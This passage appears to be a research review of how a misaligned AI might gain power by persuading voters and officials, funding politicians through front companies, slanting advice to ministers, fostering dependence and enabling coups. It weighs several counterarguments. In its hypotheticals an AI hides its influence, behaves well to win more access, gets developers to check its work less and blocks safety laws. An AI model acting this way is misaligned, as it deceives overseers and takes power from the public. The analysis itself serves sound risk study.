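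These figures come from counting people's answers to a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared with the 13 pp on the agreement scale. Relative to the normal spread in people's views, the open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

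The covert chatbot may have had so little effect because it could argue only when the policy came up, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An AI could raise the subject itself, but users would then be more likely to notice. An AI might also do better with choices on which people have no settled view. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people pick an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Some of the books were sponsored, which people weren't told, and the chatbots could steer them towards those books. Choosing a contractor or supplier may be more like picking a book than like changing one's politics.

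An AI can also argue openly while hiding that it is an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 of the awards that users give when a comment shifts their view. Linch puts this at around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

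The researchers ran this experiment without the forum's permission and dropped it after a backlash. A misaligned AI would not ask for permission either, so the experiment is better evidence than most about such an AI. Its weakness is that people on that forum have asked for an argument and expect to read it, which is rare.

### Reaching people

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Experiments that pay people to take part measure only the second step.

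AI is good at persuading people once they engage with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive. Getting people to engage is much harder. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign only 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted replied.

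At that reply rate, even if every voter who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift among everyone the campaign contacted would be about 0.2 points. The campaign may have been unlucky or clumsy, but Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), which summarises a news feature in *Science*, mentions a similar case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

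Better technology may not overcome this reluctance, because part of it is a dislike of being approached. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the US and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them. People disliked attempts to change their minds and also disliked hearing from an AI instead of a person.

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, and Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements and many other things affect polls and votes. The low response to the texts is stronger evidence.

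Simon reports that when Chen and colleagues included the cost of reaching people, chatbots persuaded voters for $48 to $75 each, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, an AI that accumulated $1 billion could persuade 13 to 21 million voters, compared with 10 million through ordinary campaigning. The real numbers would be lower, since a campaign talks to the easiest people first and the price rises after that. AI would make mass persuasion cheaper, but a rich candidate could already buy a lot of it.

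A misaligned AI behind a popular chatbot would not have to seek out people to persuade. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. The eight-week experiment is the closest test of this situation. A shift of 1 pp across a whole country would not be trivial. Some elections are decided by less than that, and the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* gives less than 1 pp as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising moves vote choices.

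But a chatbot that slanted its answers to everybody would leave evidence in every user's chats. A journalist could pose as a supporter of one party and then of the other and compare the replies. The AI could avoid this by slanting its answers only for certain users, which would shrink the effect again.

### Fading, warnings and rivals

Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer measurably more generous than the control group. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

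The effect of persuasion fades, but a campaign can work around this by talking to people in the last week before a vote. An AI that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to the same people, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people stop listening.

Warning people that a chatbot may try to persuade them can also reduce its influence. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) read a few sentences explaining that someone can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may then present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent, but did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the chatbot would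 argue made no further difference.

The participants read the warning just before the conversation, so a warning read years earlier may do less. Even then, about half of the effect remained. In earlier research, just labeling a message as AI-written has not reduced its persuasiveness, so people may need to be told that the AI could have a motive. Such a warning would be hard to arrange for a misaligned AI whose developers think it has no such motive.

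Opponents can also argue back. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of a conversation that had promoted a conspiracy theory. If both sides of a dispute use similarly skilled AI persuaders, much of their effect should cancel out, as it does when two parties buy the same amount of advertising.

This defence has two gaps. First, opponents can't answer private conversations they don't know about the way they can answer a television advertisement. Second, both sides may be renting the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply persuasive AI, which could decide what positions it will argue for. A misaligned model could do something similar without its supplier's knowledge, by deliberately arguing a little less persuasively for one side.

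### One official or a whole electorate

An electorate is hard for an AI to persuade because it has to reach millions of people and keep them persuaded until they vote. An official is only one person, and may need to stay persuaded only long enough to make a single decision.

Reaching the official may be easy, particularly if the official already uses an AI assistant for advice. It also matters less if the persuasion wears off. A voter has to stay persuaded until election day, but an official only has to stay persuaded until the contract is signed, and it stays in force even if the official later changes their mind.

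An average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to one particular person. The participants in these experiments were volunteers who had no stake in the outcome and could change their answers without consequence. An official may have defended the opposite policy in public for years, and will have colleagues who ask what has changed. Officials also tend to know their subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over people was only slightly smaller with better-informed participants (5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0).

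Important decisions often need several people as well, which can magnify a modest advantage in persuading individuals. Suppose all five members of a committee opposed a plan and behaved like the participants who began as opponents. The most successful group of human persuaders persuaded 34 per cent of those participants, which would give it a 22 per cent chance of winning a majority of the committee. The AI persuaded 48 per cent, which would give it a 46 per cent chance, roughly double.

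Now suppose the plan must get past five such committees in a row. The AI has about a 2 per cent chance of persuading them all, compared with about 0.05 per cent for the human persuaders. The AI is about forty times more likely to succeed, but it would still almost certainly fail. Real committees would be harder to persuade than paid volunteers, and their members influence one another. But an AI could also choose its committees, try again after a defeat, or replace a stubborn member with a friendlier one.

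### Whether slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take power with much less than the ability to talk anybody into anything. A few people in history have talked their way from obscurity to control of a country, so this is humanly possible. An AI could pick ambitious people and help them rise. If most of them failed, it could put more effort into those who were making progress.

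The essay replies to a friend who thinks there is something like an efficient market for power, in which societies notice when someone is gaining too much of it and push back, whereas a software flaw stays there until somebody exploits it. The essay argues that societies have failed to do this before, usually in a crisis, and that advanced AI could itself cause a crisis by putting many people out of work. Lenin had no success for years until the First World War gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one.

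Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon were persuasive, but none of them relied on persuasion alone. Napoleon took power with soldiers and Lenin with armed insurgents. Hitler comes closest to having taken power through institutions, since he was lawfully appointed chancellor and parliament then voted him the power to make laws. But his party had a large private army on the streets, and the police had already arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against him. These cases show that persuasive people can gather followers who are willing to use force, but they are weaker evidence that persuasion could win power without it.

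Backing many people at once also increases the risk that someone exposes the AI, which the essay doesn't discuss. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming to lead a country and a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposing the AI. If the AI backs a thousand people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, but the chance that none exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. These numbers are invented, but an ambitious person is surely more likely to expose the AI, if only by telling a friend about it, than to become a dictator.

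The AI's best defense against exposure would be to keep its candidates from knowing anything they could reveal. A politician who thinks of the AI as an excellent speechwriter has no secret to tell, but also owes it nothing and might stop using it after taking office.

The essay argues that people are easy to recruit, based partly on what it calls "AI psychosis", in which heavy users of chatbots develop delusions and sometimes wreck their lives for the sake of a character the chatbot plays. This shows that present systems can gain a strong hold over some people. But those people are probably more vulnerable than average, as the essay accepts, and someone in that state is unlikely to win an election or run a company well. One reader suggested a more plausible version, in which a likeable AI becomes the trusted go-between for a handful of talented people who would never otherwise have worked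 together. The reader also noticed that engineers and security experts, whose help would be most useful, seem to be among the least likely to grow attached to a chatbot.

Another reader doubted that superhuman persuasion would come early, because evolution has spent a very long time improving people's ability to persuade one another, but not their ability to do mathematics. The experiments are now evidence against this view for written argument. Linch's best guess is that AI systems in autumn 2026 were still somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broader sense, which includes friendship, reputation and leadership.

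The essay is most convincing about persuading small numbers of people. It suggests that an AI would begin with the head of an AI company, who already talks to the system and wants to believe it has turned out well. An AI that won this person's trust might need only to convince its developers that it was safe, so that they gave it more access and checked its work less often. It would not have to persuade an electorate or control a thousand politicians. Unlike voters, developers can test the system and inspect its records, but they would have to remain suspicious enough to do so.

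## Influencing governments

A government can undo most of what an AI might gain through money, hired workers or companies. It can freeze accounts, dissolve a firm, or order a developer to switch a system off. It also sets the rules for using these powers, so an AI with influence over a government could weaken the ones that threaten it most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such an AI might also push for more data centres, less regulation of AI, faster progress in robotics, and greater concentration of power.

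An AI could influence a government from outside, by funding politicians or changing what the public believes, or from inside, by advising officials or taking over some of their tasks. All of this already happens in some form, but people were in charge in every real case described here, and nothing suggests that a misaligned AI was directing them.

### Political spending and lobbying

An AI that wanted to fund politicians would need a person or company to be named as the donor. In the United States, much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. They have to report their donors, but a donor can be a company. If Ruth agreed, Elmwood Freight could give $1 million, and the public record would show only Elmwood as the donor. Lobbyists also have to register and name their clients. The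 client would again be Elmwood, and the AI could write the briefings.

The AI industry's own spending gives some idea of what this money can buy. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and prominent individuals to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). The super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). These super PACs belong to two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic,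 wants stronger safeguards.

Neither network gained much from its election spending. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent in any competitive race, but she lost.

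The networks had become cautious by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

An AI with the $1 billion discussed earlier could have outspent both networks twelve times over. These results suggest that it would still struggle to buy elections on a subject voters feel strongly about, especially against a well-funded opponent. It might do better by funding politicians who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, which is unlikely to change who wins but may earn the winner's goodwill. Sledge traces the approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Legislators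 could be influenced by a fund like that even if it spent nothing on their races, because they would not want to be its next target.

Voters may learn little about a donor's aims from the campaign ads it funds. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

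Financial records are more likely to expose a hidden donor. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog believes this broke the disclosure rules. A new company that gives away millions but does no business will attract journalists, and would look much more suspicious than a haulage firm with real trucks and customers.

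An AI might not need to set up its own political group. It could donate to people who already campaign for the policies it wants, such as light regulation or rules that would burden its rivals. Its donations would look like everyone else's, and politicians would hear arguments that many people sincerely believe.

### Campaigns aimed at public opinion

To change what a whole country believes, an AI would have to get its material in front of people, which is harder than writing something persuasive. It would need editors to publish its articles or social media users to share its videos, though they wouldn't have to know where the material came from. Fact-checkers might expose the content as false, and the companies whose services the AI used might discover who was behind it.

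In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two campaigns of this kind, one Russian and one Iranian. People ran both campaigns, using ChatGPT as a tool.

The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the campaign's operators appear to have controlled a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre hired local researchers, who produced most of its original content and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

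During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators also released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. In Peru, they said they had posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least one school held such an event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

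The Iranian campaign, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

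OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5. These ratings reflect how widely the stories spread, and there is no evidence that either campaign changed a law or decided an election. The Russian operators also told their superiors that they had caused events they had nothing to do with.

AI added less to these campaigns than one might expect. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI. The Iranians gained more from AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that Iranians running a similar campaign a few years ago would have found it much harder to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

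The think tank is more relevant to an AI takeover than the fake recordings. An anonymous account on a job site would struggle to keep skilled staff, but the Social Research Center kept researchers working in good faith for an employer whose identity they didn't know. A misaligned AI could set up a similar organisation, and its staff would have no more reason to be suspicious than the Center's researchers had.

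Detection might also be harder. The Russians and Iranians left evidence in their ChatGPT accounts, where OpenAI could find it. A misaligned AI running on its developer's computers would leave evidence there too, which the developer could find if it thought to look. An AI running on rented computers elsewhere might leave no record with any AI company.

### Advice to officials

An AI adviser needs far less help to influence a government than a political campaign does. An official has to find it useful enough to keep asking it questions, and has to act on some of the answers. Nobody else has to cooperate or even know that the official is consulting it.

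Some leaders already ask chatbots for advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, including whether his government should do the opposite of what it was planning. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Both men decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, and there is no sign in either case that the advice was slanted.

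Kyle's records show one way bad advice could come to light, but many leaders' conversations with chatbots will stay private. Slanted advice would also be hard to recognise. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI could nudge someone who is choosing between two actions towards the one that suits its plan. If a minister can't decide between two sites for a data centre, there are presumably good arguments for both, so an expert who checked the advice might find nothing wrong with it. Someone might notice a pattern only by comparing hundreds of answers to different officials, and the developer may be the only one with access to them all.

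### One ruler or many decision-makers

An AI's advice has the most influence when the person receiving it can decide alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that, until robots are as capable and common as people, an AI seeking power would depend on people to act in the physical world and to keep it supplied with electricity and hardware. It would therefore have to influence people, but in a government or company with a strong hierarchy it would only need to influence the leaders, because they direct everyone below them.

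The AI might persuade a dictator that what it wants is in the dictator's interest. It could also offer technological or political advantages in exchange for the dictator's cooperation, or use blackmail. Bengio and colleagues add that autocracies lack certain checks and balances, so they are more likely to take unjustified risks that help such an AI gain power.

A bargain differs from the hidden influence discussed so far because the dictator would know that an AI was asking for something. But the dictator might have strong reasons to keep the arrangement secret from rivals. A state could also give the AI things that money can't easily buy, such as a data centre closed to inspectors.

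However, even dictators depend on generals, party officials and relatives, any of whom may object to an adviser that is gaining too much influence. Nikita Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him as leader of the Soviet Union in 1964. An AI that had won over only Khrushchev would have had to start again with people who might have blamed it for his mistakes. Dictators also tend to be suspicious of anyone powerful enough to replace them. Elsewhere in their paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a deal between people and a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI was strong enough to break it. A careful dictator might reach the same conclusion, but one who was losing a war might take the risk anyway. And persuading one dictator would give the AI influence over only one country.

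In a system with many independent decision-makers, an AI's plan may need the cooperation of a legislature, several agencies and the courts, and the opposition would benefit from exposing it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that each time the AI approaches someone, it risks revealing part of the plan. Approaching 20 legislators is therefore much riskier than approaching one ruler.

This protection has two weaknesses. The first is that dividing power also makes it easier to block things. In the earlier example of five committees, an AI with a 46 per cent chance of persuading each one had only about a 2 per cent chance of getting a plan through all five. To block a new law on AI safety, the AI would need to persuade only one committee, and the same odds would give it about a 95 per cent chance of success. An AI that mainly wanted to be left alone could therefore do quite well in a democracy.

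Decision-makers may also be less independent than they appear. If most legislators, judges and civil servants consulted the same AI model, it could influence them without having to approach them. Bengio and colleagues' argument would then apply to a democracy as well, because one adviser would have influence over many separate offices.

### Albania's AI minister

An AI can also affect what a government does by carrying out public tasks, such as assessing benefit claims or choosing contractors. This requires an official to assign it the task and other staff to treat its output as a decision. The people most likely to expose a slanted system are those who lose from it. A company that fails to win a contract has reason to ask why and can often appeal. But if a system delays every inspection of a certain kind by a few weeks, nobody in particular loses anything, so the slant is more likely to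 go unnoticed.

The best-known example is Diella, which began as a virtual assistant on Albania's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts, to keep them free of corruption. Diella was never legally a minister, and the presidential decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

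Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026. It stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports that the court, in its full reasoning, called Diella an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body.

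The court rejected the case largely on procedural grounds. It found that the decrees concerned one prime minister and set no general rules, so it could not review them in the way the members of parliament wanted. It also found that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. The decrees therefore stayed in force, and the ruling settled Diella's legal status without examining how much influence its output has. Being legally classed as a platform would do little to limit a misaligned AI's influence if officials approved whatever it recommended.

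The scandal that followed Diella's appointment concerned suspected corruption by people. In December 2025, the head of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest during an investigation into rigged contracts. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Whether or not that is fair, officials who rig a contract would find it convenient to say that a computer chose the winner. Conversely, if an AI started to favour certain companies, investigators in a country with a history of corruption would probably look first for an official who had taken a bribe.

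### When nobody can dismiss the adviser

Dependence on an AI system gives the system power over a government, because officials may put up with behaviour they have noticed and dislike if replacing the system would be expensive. This can happen even though the government usually has the legal right to stop using it. Suppose a tax office uses an AI to choose which returns to check and has no staff left who can do this. Training new staff would take a year and cost $200 million in lost revenue. If officials discovered that the AI was sparing certain companies, they would have a financial reason to keep it as long as the favouritism cost less than $200 million.

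The AI would have much less power if the office could replace it with another system within a week. Officials would then lose only about $4 million by switching, so they would tolerate much less from it. But a replacement built on the same model might have the same flaw.

Software can be hard to get rid of, even when it has no goals. The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, reported losses that had never happened, and courts convicted hundreds of branch managers based on its figures. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained serious errors, but branches were still using it in 2025 because its replacement was delayed.

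*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a whole government could lose control of its decisions to AI. AI systems work faster than people, so institutions start to treat human judgement as a source of delay. Each time they bypass their staff's judgement, the staff become less able to question the AI, which gives the institutions more reason to bypass them again. Eventually people still vote and hold office but can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments adopt measures such as formal procedures for contesting decisions.

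The simulation works out what would follow if Sahoo's account of institutions were right. It contains no observations of a real government losing its abilities in this way, so these figures are not forecasts. The proposed remedy is still sensible. Sahoo would require people to make some important decisions without AI recommendations, even when this is slower, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it.

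A government could test whether it had become dependent on an AI system by inserting deliberate mistakes into the system's recommendations and counting how many its officials catch. If they caught 80 per cent in the first year and 20 per cent in the fifth, they would be losing the ability to check its work. This is a better test than counting how often officials overrule the system, because a low figure might only mean that the system is usually right. The government could not detect dependence from its laws, which might not have changed. Officials could also switch the system off for a month, without warning its operators, and measure how much of the work still got done.

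The clearest evidence that an AI adviser already had power over ministers would be a failed attempt to remove it. For example, ministers might agree that it was harming the public and have the legal power to stop using it, but keep it because nobody else could do the work.

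## Whether institutions would resist capture or absorb it

If ministers couldn't govern without an AI adviser, judges, rival politicians, journalists, trade unions and voters could still object, and they might undo whatever the AI had gained. But they might come to depend on AI in the same way. Courts would then still sit and elections would still take place, but people's wishes would count for less and less.

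### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case that institutions would give way. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But it suggests that it may matter more that these systems can't run without people. Cafés sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour.

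Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they might refuse an order or join a coup.

The next premise is that AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated ones. AI may be able to do those too. Firms that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose little by ignoring its citizens. The warning signs might also appear late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

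Some oil-rich states already work a little like this. They get their income from oil instead of taxpayers, and tend to be less accountable as a result. However, Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was a stable democracy long before it found any. Pensioners do little paid work either, and politicians court them anyway because they vote. So people would not automatically lose their say once nobody needed their labour. But Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and there is no precedent for a state that needs hardly anyone.

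The last premise is that trouble in one part of society spreads to the others. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but people now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

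Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, since a movement that ruined its own community tended to disappear with it. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not have that limit.

None of this requires an AI that wants power, but a misaligned AI that did want it would benefit, because the people who might have stopped it would already have lost much of their money and influence.

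### The helpers that a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to sudden seizures of power, mainly by human plotters such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs helpers, who can refuse. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

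AI could replace the helpers. A president might fill government offices with AI systems trained to obey the president above all. The head of an AI company could act in secret, by telling the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until armies and ministries were using AI systems that served one person. A misaligned AI that helped design its successors might make them loyal to itself in the same way.

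A coup can already succeed with very few soldiers if the others stay out of it. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 troops removed the president, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that involved only 10. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Most of the paths that worry Davidson and colleagues involve military robots, but in one of them plotters target this expectation directly. Almost all of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has wide support. The officers then give way because each believes the others already have. A misaligned adviser could do the same without being hacked.

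They also mention, without judging how plausible it is, a path that needs no violence or lawbreaking. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI could keep growing faster than the rest of the economy until it owned nearly everything. For example, a company that started with 1 per cent of the economy and grew by 30 per cent a year, while everything else grew by 3 per cent, would reach half in about 20 years.

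A legislature would have time to tax the company or break it up. But competition cases take years, and the company could hide its size behind subsidiaries. It would also only have to block new laws, not pass them.

All of these scenarios need AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and most need people to have given it important jobs first.

### Whether people would fight back

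The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that stories like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out the people who would object, and include only feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next. History suggests that people do push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. The workers AI threatens include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

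People can also react to something before it happens. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people believed AI was about to take control, they might restrict it first. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, so this turning point would probably not come everywhere at once, and an AI that captured one of them would still have to deal with the others.

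Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they don't describe a movement that succeeds. They discuss using the state to protect people's income and culture, and argue that this could backfire. They also discuss protest, but expect AI surveillance to help states stop it before it becomes effective.

Jedlička doesn't claim that an uprising would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a government that crushes an uprising may emerge stronger. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI, such as those whose jobs depend on it, so the conflict would be partly between groups of people. A misaligned AI could support the group that suited it, and Jedlička suggests in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced system might start such upheavals itself.

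Most of the protests so far are about issues like jobs and pay, not about AI gaining control of institutions, but they could still help prevent that. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people because they need people, a union that keeps its members in their jobs also preserves some of their political power, even if it only meant to protect their wages.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that resistance may never begin. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering, but culture shapes what they want in the first place. If AI gradually changed people's values, they might feel no loss and so have no reason to object.

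This worry is reasonable for slow changes in taste or belief, but less so for economic and political decline, which Sahoo accepts that people can see. Resistance could start with those visible losses. In 2026, the AI industry's political groups mostly avoided competitive races, apparently because AI was so unpopular. It is less clear whether that hostility would last through ten years of cheap goods and useful advice.

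### Limiting power instead of capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but deny that this must make it powerful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. A highly capable system that can't send a payment or change a record has very little power. They therefore favor limiting what AI systems can do in the world over relying on those systems to have good goals.

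Engineers can already give a system access only to what its job requires, make its actions reversible, have it shut down automatically when it crosses a set limit, and audit it regularly. For example, Elmwood Freight could let its AI plan routes but give it no part in loans. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because either the person would end up approving decisions without checking them or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor.

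Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do most to keep AI under control, since a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish firms that keep close control. Each may be right about a different kind of failure. If the AI sends lorries to the wrong town, Elmwood loses money, so Ruth will pay for controls that prevent it. But if the AI makes her more dependent on it every year while profits rise, the accounts will show no loss. No competitor will win her customers by being less dependent, so regulation would have to deal with this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for regulation in keeping people in control.

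They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments in which AI beat champion debaters don't settle this, because people gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy and the donations were only pence. But an AI that worked through institutions might seldom need that kind of persuasion. Ruth signs what the AI gives her because it has made her rich, and a minister follows good advice because it wins votes.

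The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment. One reason to doubt this claim is that people have to keep choosing to impose the limits. An AI that plans routes well will seem a sensible choice for setting prices, and then for handling contracts. Each extension may be reasonable given the AI's record so far, but an AI that was behaving well in order to be given more access would have the same record.

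### The comparison with corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace tests the usual argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Large companies pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do things no individual can, and gather money and influence. By the same reasoning, they should have taken over the world, but people generally regard them as a manageable problem. Grace concludes that the argument is either wrong or missing an explanation of what makes AI different.

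Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power by itself. A person's power depends heavily on whether other people employ them, pay them, listen to them and let them vote. AI systems may get few of these advantages. The most intelligent people don't run the world now, and members of Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, have no special influence.

One possible difference is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part in something monstrous or tell a journalist about it. Grace anticipates this reply and says that the argument for catastrophe should then include it, which it easily can. A company also can't copy its best manager a thousand times, and it gets harder to coordinate as it hires more people. A company run entirely by AI would have fewer of these limits. The record of corporations is therefore weak evidence of what would happen without the human staff,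 and Kulveit and colleagues could cite it in support of their first premise.

Grace's point about employment and rights is stronger, but the existence of companies weakens it too. An AI with no legal rights of its own could use Elmwood's legal rights, as long as Ruth kept signing for the company.

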